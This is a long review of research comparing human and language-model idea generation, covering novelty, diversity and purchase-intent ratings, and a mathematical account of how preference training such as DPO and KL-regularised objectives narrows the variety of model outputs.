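GPT-4 writes fluently, so its ideas might have appealed to customers mainly because it described them well. Terwiesch and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 rewrite all 200 student ideas in the style of its own ideas, telling it not to add details. A new panel rated the original and rewritten ideas, and nobody saw both versions of the same idea. Rewriting raised purchase intent by only 0.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.3). GPT-4's own ideas had led by six to nine points, so style can explain at most a small part of that lead.

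Terwiesch and colleagues point out that the business students may have been unusually good at presenting ideas, so style might matter more in a comparison with other people. The test also holds the content of each idea fixed. If GPT-4 makes its products attractive by inventing extra features, such as the storage in the chair, that advantage counts as part of the idea rather than the wording, even though adding a feature to a description takes no effort.

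The new panel also gave the original student ideas an average purchase intent of 55.6%, compared with 40.4% from the first panel. The first panel had seen them alongside GPT-4's ideas, which may have made them look weaker, though the panels could also have differed in other ways. So the percentages can only be used to compare ideas that the same panel rated, and a score of 46% or 49% does not predict what share of students would buy a product.

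Length does not explain the results either. In the product study, adjusting for word count barely changed GPT-4's advantage in purchase intent. GPT-4's business ideas were longer than the human ones on average, but Boussioux and colleagues found much the same differences in novelty and value after adjusting for length.

### Ideas that are both novel and attractive

Terwiesch and colleagues sorted all 400 product ideas into four groups, according to whether each idea was above or below the median for purchase intent and for novelty. They did this because averages cannot show whether the more novel ideas were also the less attractive ones.

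| Group | Students | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| High purchase intent, high novelty | 48 | 48 |
| High purchase intent, low novelty | 30 | 74 |
| Low purchase intent, high novelty | 69 | 34 |
| Low purchase intent, low novelty | 53 | 44 |

GPT-4 and the students produced the same number of ideas that rated above the median for both purchase intent and novelty, though this count doesn't show how far above the median each idea was. GPT-4's lead in purchase intent came from products that customers wanted but did not find especially new, while the students' lead in novelty came from unusual products that fewer customers wanted.

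The students and GPT-4 differed in how often their ideas were high in purchase intent or novelty, but within each source, novel ideas were about as likely as familiar ones to be high in purchase intent. Of the students' 200 ideas, 78 were high in purchase intent and 117 in novelty. If the two qualities were unrelated, about 46 ideas (78 × 117 / 200) would be high in both, and the actual number was 48. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives about 50, and the actual number was also 48. Across all 400 ideas, the correlation between novelty and purchase intent was −0.08, which is not distinguishable from zero.

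People may also have good ideas that a model would never generate. To test this, Terwiesch and colleagues measured how far each student idea was from the nearest GPT-4 idea, using 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Purchase intent was lower on average for the more distant student ideas, by about 2.9 percentage points for every 0.1 of distance, and those ideas were not rated as more novel.

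However, distance explained only about 8% of the variation in purchase intent among the students' ideas, so some distant ideas did well. Customers may also underrate a product that meets a need they have not yet thought about. If a company will develop only its best idea, finding a few good distant ideas could justify reading many poor ones. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that whatever a model leaves out must be valuable.

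### How varied are the sets?

The difference between people and models was larger for diversity than for novelty. In the product study, the average embedding similarity was 0.221 between two student ideas, 0.414 between two GPT-4 ideas from instructions alone, and 0.428 between two from the prompt with examples. The earlier comparisons of chatbot answers used a different embedding model, so only the differences among these three figures are informative. The students' more varied style could have explained the gap, so Terwiesch and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite all 400 ideas in one neutral style. About 80% of the gap remained for the first GPT-4 set and 90% for the second, so most of it seems to come from the products themselves.

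Terwiesch and colleagues then applied three measures of diversity to their own data and to data from three other studies, including the circular-economy contest. The models' sets were less diverse by average similarity and in all 32 comparisons that used alternative measures. The size of the difference varied widely: similarity was 0.190 for GPT-3's uses for everyday objects, against 0.172 for people's, but ranged from 0.559 to 0.678 for GPT-4's business solutions, against 0.382 for people's.

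The business solutions also show that novelty and diversity can change separately. Asking GPT-4 for a different solution each time raised its average novelty to the human level. But with no persona in the prompt, these solutions still had an average similarity of 0.562, only a little below the 0.596 for solutions from separate sessions and far above the 0.382 for people's solutions.

Ma, Grandi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Capabilities of Large Language Models for Generating Diverse Design Solutions*, returned to five of the 12 engineering problems with GPT-4. They generated 4,000 solutions using eight combinations of sampling settings and eight kinds of prompt, and compared them with 500 solutions from the Mechanical Turk workers in equal sets of 50. On average, the human sets were more diverse than GPT-4's under every setting and every kind of prompt. For example, GPT-4's solutions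 for devices that froth milk, at its least random setting, scored 24% below people's on one of the four measures.

Unlike the first study, this one had no human ratings of feasibility or novelty, so it cannot show whether GPT-4's designs were more practical than GPT-3's. It also did not ask for a single list of 100 solutions, which had led GPT-3 to repeat itself. In most conditions, GPT-4 wrote five solutions at a time with access to its earlier ones, but the human sets were still more diverse. The way Ma and colleagues asked for solutions therefore does not fully explain the low diversity in the first study.

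Some human solutions resembled GPT-4's. Ma and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from a solution's embedding whether GPT-4 or a person had written it. On unseen solutions, it correctly labelled all of GPT-4's. It also correctly labelled 16 of 20 human solutions for frothing milk, but only 5 of 20 for the exercise device, and labelled the rest as GPT-4's. The training data contained four times as many GPT-4 solutions as human ones, which would push a classifier towards the GPT-4 label, so these errors exaggerate the overlap. They still suggest that the difference between people and models varies considerably from one problem to another.

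### Do newer models differ?

The ratings of novelty, feasibility, value and purchase intent in all three comparisons are for models available in 2023, and later models could score differently. To measure diversity, Terwiesch and colleagues repeated the product task with eight other models, the newest from February 2025. The table gives diversity as 1 minus the average similarity.

| Source of ideas | Version released | Diversity |
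|---|---|---|
| Students | – | 0.773 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 0.756 |
| Gemini Pro 2.0 | February 2025 | 0.752 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 0.752 |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 0.700 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | June 2024 | 0.682 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | June 2023 | 0.680 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 0.679 |
| GPT-4, instructions only | March 2023 | 0.585 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 0.495 |

Every model except o3-mini produced more diverse ideas than the original GPT-4. None matched the students, but the best came close. GPT-4 Turbo closed about nine-tenths of the gap between GPT-4 and the students, and Terwiesch and colleagues got closer still by pooling ideas from several companies' models or varying the persona in the prompt.

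Newer models did not consistently produce more diverse ideas. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model from 2023, scored about the same for diversity as GPT-4o from 2024. One of the newest models, o3-mini, scored lowest, and a disproportionate number of its ideas were desk organisers. DeepSeek R1 was among the most diverse, although it came out in the same month as o3-mini and is also a reasoning model, meaning that it works through intermediate steps before answering.

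Part of the improvement over GPT-4 may come from differences in procedure. The original GPT-4 ideas were generated at a temperature of 0.7, ten at a time, with summaries of the earlier ideas in the prompt. For the other models, the researchers used default settings and drew 100 ideas at random from 2,000. They also measured only diversity in this comparison, so it is unclear whether the more varied output contains more products that are both new and attractive or more of the unusual ones that customers did not want. Finding out would require new ratings.

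## Why do some studies find models' ideas more novel and less feasible?

In some comparisons, judges rate models' ideas as more novel than people's, the reverse of the results for engineering designs, business ideas and student products. In the best-documented case, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared research proposals from a model with proposals from researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language.

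Forty-nine researchers each received $300 to write a proposal within ten days, with a further $1,000 for the five proposals that reviewers rated highest. They chose among seven topics, such as reducing social bias or improving computer code, and the model wrote a proposal on each topic they chose, so a difference in topics could not explain a difference in ratings. All proposals had to be about new ways of prompting language models, because such projects are cheap to carry out. Seventy-nine reviewers, 24 of whom had also written proposals, then rated the proposals without knowing who had written them.

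A language model rewrote every proposal in the same style, and one of the researchers checked that the human proposals had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten human and model proposals apart were right half the time. The model's proposals were still longer, averaging 1,186 words against 902 for the human proposals.

### Generating and selecting the model's proposals

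For each topic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet retrieved related papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas. The prompt included the titles of its earlier ideas and an instruction not to repeat them. Software then removed any idea whose embedding similarity to an earlier one was above 0.8, leaving about 200 (5%). The share of new ideas fell as the model generated more, so continuing would mainly have produced repeats.

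Claude expanded the remaining ideas into full proposals, and an automatic check for novelty and feasibility removed about 1% of them. Claude then ranked the rest over five rounds, comparing proposals in pairs and giving a point to the better one. The top-ranked proposals went to the reviewers. One of the researchers also chose 49 proposals by hand from the same pool, and 17 of these were also in Claude's selection.

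| Average rating, 1 to 10 | People | Model, ranked by Claude | Model, chosen by a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

On the novelty scale, 5 meant that an idea differed from existing work but not enough for a new paper, and 6 meant that it probably differed enough. The model's lead of 0.8 points falls around that threshold. The lead remained significant when Si and colleagues averaged the reviews of each idea, and when they compared each reviewer's scores for human and model ideas.

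The evidence that the model's ideas were less feasible is much weaker. Reviewers judged whether a typical doctoral student could carry out the project in one to two months, and the difference of 0.27 points could easily have been due to chance. Some of their comments do suggest a difference. One model proposal required further training of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model, which would take more computing power than most university groups have. Reviewers described some human proposals as unlikely to be groundbreaking but likely to work. Across all the reviews, however, novelty and feasibility were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.07).

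Reviewers also often disagreed. When half of them picked out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An average over many reviews can still show a real difference between models' ideas and people's, but a single proposal's score is weak evidence of its quality.

### Carrying out the proposals

Novelty and likely success are hard to judge from a proposal, so the same researchers had people carry out some of the projects. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) gave each of 43 researchers a random proposal on a topic the researcher had chosen. Nineteen of the proposals came from people and 24 from the model. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Another 58 reviewers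 rated the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from.

| Average rating, 1 to 10 | People's ideas, before | People's ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for people's ideas on all four ratings. The average novelty score fell by 1.05 points for the model's ideas and by 0.01 for people's. People's ideas ended with higher scores on every rating, but with only 43 projects, none of these differences was significant when each idea was counted once. The study is therefore good evidence that the model's early lead disappeared, but only weak evidence that people's ideas were better.

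After the experiments, the scores for the model's ideas fell by 1.98 points overall and by 1.88 for effectiveness. Reviewers had often assumed beforehand that a method would work, but now they could see whether it had. One reviewer found that a model proposal called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" did little better than simply prompting for empathy. Reviewers of the finished projects also paid more attention to missing comparisons and high computing costs.

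Changes to the experiments explain little of the gap. In six of the model's projects, the researchers replaced a planned study with human raters by automatic scoring to save time and money. This suggests that the model's plans were less realistic, but leaving those projects out did not alter the conclusions. The model's projects took 94 hours on average, compared with 113 for people's. Of the 23 recruits who did not finish, only one gave up because the idea was too vague and infeasible. Most of the model's ideas were therefore feasible in the sense that a researcher could carry them out, but they worked less well than reviewers had expected.

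The fall in novelty ratings is harder to interpret, because the proposed methods had not changed. A full paper may make it easier to see that a method resembles existing ones. Poor results may also lower a reviewer's opinion of the whole project, including its novelty. Ratings of novelty and excitement were strongly correlated even in the first study (r = 0.72), which is consistent with this explanation. The follow-up cannot separate the two effects.

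### Packaging ideas and the wider evidence

*Comparing the Ideation Quality of Humans With Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Bilgram, Hahn and colleagues, 2024), a smaller study of product ideas, compared professionals' ideas with an AI system's in a blind evaluation. Here too the AI's ideas scored significantly higher for novelty. They also scored significantly higher for customer benefit and about the same for feasibility, and they made up most of the top ideas. The human ideas scored lower than the researchers had expected.

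According to Terwiesch and colleagues, ChatGPT was used to devise innovative and sustainable packaging, and a single expert judged the novelty of the ideas. Bilgram and colleagues measured this expert's emotional and cognitive reactions to check for bias and found no difference between the two sets of ideas. This is some evidence that the expert wasn't prejudiced against either source, but other experts might have rated the ideas differently. Because the reviewers of research proposals disagreed so much, one expert's ratings are weak evidence about novelty in general.

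Studies do not usually find higher novelty either. *Generative AI has not (yet?) surpassed humans in creative idea generation* (Biskjaer and de Rooij) pooled 115 effect sizes from 17 experiments published between January 2022 and January 2025. The overall difference between people and models was small and not significant. The models' ideas at first appeared more original, but further checks showed that this result came from a few studies. Explaining the conflicting findings therefore depends partly on how those few studies differ from the rest.

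### What kinds of research ideas do models propose?

A set of proposals can also use a narrow range of approaches, even when each one seems new. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) started from 11,683 published papers, about half in machine learning and half in *Nature Communications*, a journal that covers all the natural sciences. For each paper, they identified about six earlier ones that had probably led to it. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of these earlier papers, and each model generated one new idea with a motivation and a method. They then compared these ideas with the one in the published paper.

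One of the nine models, GPT-5.4-mini, also sorted all the motivations into seven types, such as a missing explanation, a lack of evidence or a shortage of resources. One type, called a bridge opportunity, is the claim that separate lines of work should be connected. It accounted for 12.1% of the human ideas and between 47.1% and 64.2% of each model's ideas. Methods that mainly combine or unify existing work appeared in 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models'. The effective number of motivation types, out of seven, was about 6.1 for people and between 2.9 and 4.4 for the models.

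Chen and colleagues also summarised each human idea, and each idea from two of the models, in one sentence and recorded its main verb. The verb was "integrate" for 34.2% of the models' ideas and 2.4% of people's. It was "replace" for 0.9% of the models' ideas and 9.1% of people's, perhaps because researchers more often swap a single part of a method that does not work well.

Describing the model in the prompt as skilled at "synthesizing ideas from existing literature" had little effect on this pattern. When Chen and colleagues used more neutral wording, the share of bridge opportunities fell from 49.7% to 44.9% for one model and rose from 52.2% to 54.5% for another. However, the neutral prompt still supplied a handful of papers and asked for one idea based on them, which may itself lead a model to combine them.

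The human ideas also had an advantage because they came from finished papers. The researchers had probably dropped or revised ideas that failed, and could describe their motivation after seeing the results. The models had one attempt and ran no experiments. Some of the difference may therefore come from comparing first proposals with finished research. Step-by-step reasoning did not bring the models closer to the published papers. When Chen and colleagues turned it on for two of them, the share of bridge opportunities rose by 21 percentage points in one and 7 in the other.

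*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash with an equal number of human papers about automated research. The model chose many of the same tasks and methods as the researchers but paired them differently. The best of several ways of generating proposals covered only about half of the human pairings, and covering more of them barely increased the number of human ideas the model matched.

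### Asking for novelty

The studies may conflict because only some of them made novelty a goal. The research topics specified "novel prompting methods" and the packaging task specified innovative solutions, while the product study did not make novelty a goal. But the researchers who wrote proposals received the same instructions as the model, so they were trying to be novel too. According to INFORMS (2024), a professional society for operations research, the people and GPT-4 in the circular-economy contest were also told from the start that novelty would count. GPT-4's solutions still scored slightly lower for novelty than people's on average.

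A general request for novelty therefore cannot explain the conflict. A request for a different idea each time might partly explain it. GPT-4 matched people's novelty in that contest when each new prompt asked for a different solution, and Claude received a similar instruction when it wrote its 4,000 research ideas. However, nobody has tested the instruction's effect on the research proposals.

### Filtering out weak or repeated ideas

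The model in the research study could discard almost all of its ideas, while each person submitted only one. These were not the people's best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 came up with theirs during the study, and on average participants ranked their submission in the top 43% of their past ideas. In the product and circular-economy studies, by contrast, nobody selected GPT-4's ideas for quality before they were rated.

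Removing repeats could raise novelty even if the ideas are not judged for quality. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 of the 4,000 short ideas are versions of one typical idea. A random draw would pick that idea one time in eight, but once the repeats are removed, it is only one of 200. The remaining ideas are therefore probably less typical than what a user would get by asking once.

The ranking probably contributed less. Claude could tell accepted conference papers from rejected ones 71.4% of the time, but it agreed with reviewers about the best and worst ideas in this study only 53.3% of the time. That test may understate its ability, because the weakest of the model's proposals had already been removed. Proposals chosen by hand scored only 0.17 points higher on novelty than those chosen by Claude's ranking. The difference in filtering is well documented, but its effect on novelty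 is a guess, because reviewers never rated a random sample of the unfiltered ideas.

### Judging a few ideas at a time

Some judges had little chance to notice repetition. In the research study, each reviewer rated between two and seven proposals, of which only about two on average came from the model, and the software had already removed the closest repeats. By contrast, evaluators in the circular-economy contest each saw about ten of GPT-4's solutions, if each batch had the same mix as the whole set. The experts who scored GPT-3's engineering designs took repetition into account directly.

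The amount of repetition that judges could see therefore fits the pattern of results, but there is also evidence against this explanation. When GPT-4 had to offer a different business solution each time, its solutions were still nearly as similar to each other, yet evaluators rated them as more novel. In the follow-up on research ideas, reviewers saw only two to five projects each, and the model's lead in novelty still disappeared. Repetition may have lowered the scores in some of the other studies, but it cannot explain the loss of that lead.

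### Mistaking unfamiliar combinations for novelty

A reviewer can easily mistake a new combination for a new idea, because a search for it may find nothing. Other researchers may have overlooked the combination, or considered it and seen no reason to pursue it. Reviewers in the research study sometimes gave credit for combinations. One called a human proposal "reasonably novel" if nobody had yet joined its two well-studied techniques, and another praised a combination in a model's proposal as unique. Unusual names may also have influenced reviewers' judgements of novelty, because the rewriting step kept each method's name.

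There is better evidence that judges can miss similarities to existing work. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for earlier work that resembled 50 research documents written by language models. They found that 24% of the documents paraphrased existing work or borrowed significantly from it. The reviewers of the research proposals could also search for earlier work, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to papers that made a proposal less novel. But a reviewer who spends half an hour rating a proposal on five scales may find fewer matches than someone whose only task is to look for them.

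These findings support the idea that judges sometimes overestimate novelty. It is still a guess that combinations are the reason, or that judges make this mistake more often with models' ideas. Chen and colleagues did not collect novelty ratings, and the researchers who did collect them did not sort the proposals by type.

### Specialists and non-specialists

The studies also compared models with different groups of people. Models' ideas scored higher for novelty than those of language researchers and packaging professionals, but lower than those of online workers, contest entrants and students. Specialists know what has worked before and may stay close to it. Reviewers described the human research proposals as more grounded in existing work and sometimes more concerned with feasibility than with novelty. Non-specialists may be less inclined to stay close to what has worked, and some of their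 unusual ideas may come from misunderstanding the task. This too is a guess, because there are only five studies and they also differed in their models, tasks and judges.

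## How can training on human preferences favour typical answers?

In preference training, people's comparisons between responses determine which kinds of response a model becomes more likely to produce. If raters even slightly prefer familiar text, training can turn that preference into a large difference in probability. Models may also become repetitive when raters don't prefer familiar text, because the usual training objective amplifies whatever most raters like.

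### The training objective and its optimum

Preference training gives each response a reward, a number meant to reflect how much people would like it. A model that only maximised this reward could give the highest-scoring answer every time. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that this is true even when several answers tie for the highest reward, since repeating one earns as much as alternating between them.

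Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy of the model from before preference training. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, gives the standard objective, which is to choose the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward r for the model's responses y to requests x. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the trained model's own responses. It is zero when each response has the same probability under both models, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities become more different. β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

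A balancing argument shows which model does best. For each response, take the reward minus β ln(π / π_ref). If this quantity were higher for one response than for another, moving a little probability to the first would improve the total, so at the optimum it must be the same for every response. Solving for π gives

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same optimum.

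According to this formula, responses with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model. If one response has a higher reward than another, its relative probability increases, and the increase is larger when β is smaller. Suppose two responses start out equally probable and one has a reward 0.2 higher. At the optimum, it is 1.2 times as probable as the other if β is 1, and 7.4 times as probable if β is 0.1.

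### A bonus for familiar text

Raters may create such differences in reward between equally good answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people who compare responses systematically prefer familiar text. They call this typicality bias and base their argument on older findings in psychology, such as that people tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly and to judge a statement as more truthful when it is easy to read.

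Zhang and colleagues write the reward as the true usefulness of a response plus a bonus for typicality:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α ln π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

The weight α measures how much raters favour typical text. The noise term ε depends only on the request, so it cancels out when two responses to the same request are compared. The reference model here is a base model. The log-probability it gives a text serves as a measure of familiarity because the model learned to predict a very large amount of human writing.

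In the formula for the optimum, the bonus becomes exp(α ln π_ref / β), which is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β. Combining it with the π_ref already there gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y) / β)

When several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives three equally useful answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α equals β, the power is 2. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum of 0.38 gives new probabilities of about 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105.

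| Power | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| 2 (α = β) | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| 4 (α = 3β) | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 1.6 |

At power 4, the most typical answer has 87% of the probability even though it is no better than the other two. The bias works as a tie-breaker, so it should matter most for requests with many acceptable answers, such as jokes and stories.

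However, the formula applies to exact texts, while a typical answer is usually an idea that can be worded in many ways. In an invented example, a river metaphor has a probability of 0.5, spread evenly over ten wordings, and a thief metaphor has a probability of 0.3 in a single wording. Squaring the probability of each wording gives a total of 10 × 0.05², or 0.025, for the river metaphor and 0.09 for the thief metaphor, so the thief metaphor becomes the more likely of the two. Typicality bias therefore favours familiar ideas only to the extent that they also have the most probable wordings.

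In practice, the reference model in preference training is also usually an instruction-tuned model, whereas Zhang and colleagues use a base model to measure familiarity. The bonus would still favour text to which the base model assigns high probability, but the two models' probabilities would no longer combine into a single power.

### How strong is the bias?

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of responses that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same request with equal correctness ratings. They then fitted a logistic regression that uses the difference in average log-probability per token to predict which response in a pair was rated more helpful.

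*Verbalized Sampling* reports an α of 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B Base is used to measure how typical a response is, and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, a model from another developer. Both estimates have a standard error of 0.07. In these regressions, a response that was one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of receiving the higher rating. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for differences in correctness gave somewhat lower values of α, 0.46 and 0.49.

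This is good evidence that raters prefer more probable text among equally correct responses, but weaker evidence of a bias, because correctness is only one part of quality. A clear, well-organised response may be both more probable and more helpful than a muddled one with the same facts, and raters' preference for it would appear in the regression as typicality bias.

Zhang and colleagues also took 2,500 pairs of responses from each of four preference datasets and checked how often five base models gave the preferred response a higher probability. The rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, where chance would give 50%. The pairs were not matched for quality, so some of the agreement may arise because better text is more probable. GPT-4 made the judgements in one of the datasets, so replacing human raters with a model does not necessarily remove the preference for typical text.

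The estimates of α cannot be used directly in the formula for the optimum, because the regression used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole response. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. A calculation that ignored this difference, with α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, would give a power of 6.7, enough to eliminate nearly all variety.

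For responses of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 on the per-token average corresponds to 0.0057 on the total. The power is then only about 1.06 if β is 0.1, and about 1.6 if β is 0.01. For ten-token responses, such as short jokes, the same calculation gives powers of about 1.6 and 6.7. These figures are rough, since the regression did not cover jokes or responses of a fixed length, but they suggest that the bias could range from mild to dominant, depending on answer length and training settings.

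### How training amplifies majority preferences

Slocum and colleagues describe a way for preference training to reduce variety without any bonus for familiar text. Suppose a share p of raters prefers response y to response y′. The usual kind of reward model, called a Bradley–Terry model, learns rewards whose difference equals the log-odds of that preference:

r(y) − r(y′) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The formula for the optimum divides this difference by β, so the odds of the two responses become

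π*(y) / π*(y′) = (π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′)) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

With β between 0.01 and 0.1, training raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of raters prefer the first response, the odds are 4 to 1. At β = 0.1 they become 4¹⁰ to 1, about a million to one. A model that started with the two responses equally probable would then give the first one 99.9999% of the time.

Even a nearly even split in preferences can have a large effect. A split of 55% to 45% corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2, and at β = 0.1 the more popular response gets 88% of the probability. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the same process makes a model settle on one of two synonyms that readers like about equally. Under the formula, an exact tie would preserve the balance in the reference model, but a slight preference for either synonym would shift it.

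Majority amplification can happen even when raters are rational and unbiased. If most people prefer a river metaphor to one about a pickpocket, training makes the river metaphor far more common than its share of the votes would justify. This favours typical answers only when the popular answer is also the familiar one. If most raters preferred the pickpocket metaphor, the same process would make the model repeat an unusual metaphor.

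Typicality bias can be seen as a special case of majority amplification, in which the majority prefers the more probable response. It offers a reason why majorities would so often prefer familiar text. Majority amplification could also contribute to the similarity between different companies' models, if the companies collect ratings from people with similar tastes, but Slocum and colleagues did not test this.

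Both derivations describe the optimum, which real training may never reach. Models rarely favour one acceptable answer over another by a million to one. Newer models, for example, used metaphors other than a river in about a fifth of their answers about time. Reward models also make mistakes, and developers stop training before fully optimising the objective. The formulas therefore predict the direction of the change better than its size.

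### Controlling variety separately

Slocum and colleagues trace the amplification to the fact that β does two jobs. The divergence penalty is the difference between two quantities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

The first, called cross-entropy, is high when the model gives responses that are improbable under the reference model. The second is the model's own entropy, which is high when its responses are varied. Lowering β to let the model improve on the reference model therefore also lowers the reward for variety.

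Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, gives entropy a weight of its own. With this weight written as λ, the objective becomes

E[r(x, y)] + λH(π) − βH(π, π_ref)

At the new optimum, the raters' odds are raised to the power 1/λ instead of 1/β, and the reference model's probabilities to the power β/λ. Setting λ equal to β gives ordinary preference training. If λ is 1 and the reference model favours neither response, a response that raters prefer 80% of the time appears 80% of the time. Raising λ to only 0.2, with β at 0.1, has much less effect at the optimum, where the preferred response would still appear 99.9% of the time.

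In their main experiment, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on people's comparisons of chatbot responses. They compared Soft Preference Learning with DPO, raising the temperature to make DPO's responses more varied. For each of 500 requests, they generated 16 responses and measured differences in meaning, disagreements between responses and variety of content. They also measured quality in three ways, including having GPT-4o mini compare the models' answers with GPT-4's.

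Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO at higher temperatures for all nine pairings of quality and diversity measures. It also beat several other sampling methods on six of them. When prompted for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, the DPO model repeatedly named the doctor Amelia. Raising the temperature to 1.4 produced other names but also strings of nonsense, whereas Soft Preference Learning produced more varied names in readable stories. Quality still fell as λ rose, although most responses remained readable.

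Some amplification of the majority's preferences is useful. Raters disagreed in 37% of comparisons in the data, and much of this disagreement was probably random error. Giving extra weight to the majority filters out some of that error, just as a vote among several doctors can be more reliable than one doctor's opinion. This may be why proportional answers were not the best choice in practice.

Mathematics problems showed a similar pattern. Slocum and colleagues let models attempt each problem up to 128 times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where the most probable method usually works. On the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions, Soft Preference Learning did 10% better than DPO after 128 attempts, and needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result.

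Both methods learned from the same comparisons, so these experiments support the claim that the training objective itself reduces variety. They do not show how much typicality bias contributes, because a larger λ softens every difference between responses, whether it comes from familiarity, majority taste or real quality.

### Rewarding rare answers

Developers can also reward variety directly. If variety falls only because training favours the more common good answers, favouring the rarer ones should restore it without much loss of quality. Lanchantin and colleagues tested this with Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO).

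Ordinary DPO typically takes several responses to the same request and trains the model to prefer the one with the highest reward to the one with the lowest. DivPO instead forms a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group, and trains the model to prefer the rarest response in the first to the most common response in the second. A response can count as rare because the model gives it a low probability or because its words are infrequent. A setting called ρ determines how far below the top score a response may fall and still be in the high-scoring group.

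One experiment used a reward that did not depend on raters' tastes. The task for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The reward was 1 if the answer was in the right format and 0 otherwise, so all correctly formatted answers earned the same reward. Before further training, the model gave the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Each version of the model then produced 10,000 answers, and a separate reward model scored the quality of those in the right format.

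| Version | Answers in the right format | Different details per 100 valid answers | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 45.5% | 24.1 | 0.141 |
| DPO on a fixed set of answers | 99.3% | 20.4 | 0.142 |
| DPO on newly generated answers | 100.0% | 8.5 | 0.139 |
| DivPO on a fixed set of answers | 98.7% | 45.0 | 0.139 |
| DivPO on newly generated answers | 99.8% | 54.1 | 0.141 |

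The third column averages the results for names, cities and occupations, and the DivPO rows use word frequency to measure rarity. A model with more valid answers has more chances to repeat itself, so the percentages are not fully comparable. The original model gave an average of about 1,100 different details in 4,551 valid answers. DPO on a fixed set gave about 2,000 in 9,925, so its lower percentage does not clearly show a loss of variety. DPO on newly generated answers clearly shows a loss, because it gave only about 850 different details in 9,999 valid answers.

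Neither typicality bias nor majority preferences can explain that loss, because the reward was the same for every valid answer. At the optimum, the relative probabilities of those answers should have stayed the same. Lanchantin and colleagues point instead to a feedback loop. When a model trains on its own latest answers, any name that happens to become more common also appears more often in the next round of training data, so training can reduce variety even when the objective does not reward it.

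DivPO prevented this with little or no loss of quality, though the task used a single prompt and required little skill. In a less artificial test, Lanchantin and colleagues trained the same model on 10,000 real requests from WildChat and used GPT-4 to compare its answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. They measured diversity by counting the different words in 32 answers to each request.

| Version | Share of comparisons won | Different words |
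|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 25.2% | 1,393 |
| DPO | 38.8% | 995 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.1 | 42.0% | 1,181 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.4 | 42.5% | 1,455 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.5 | 32.8% | 1,910 |

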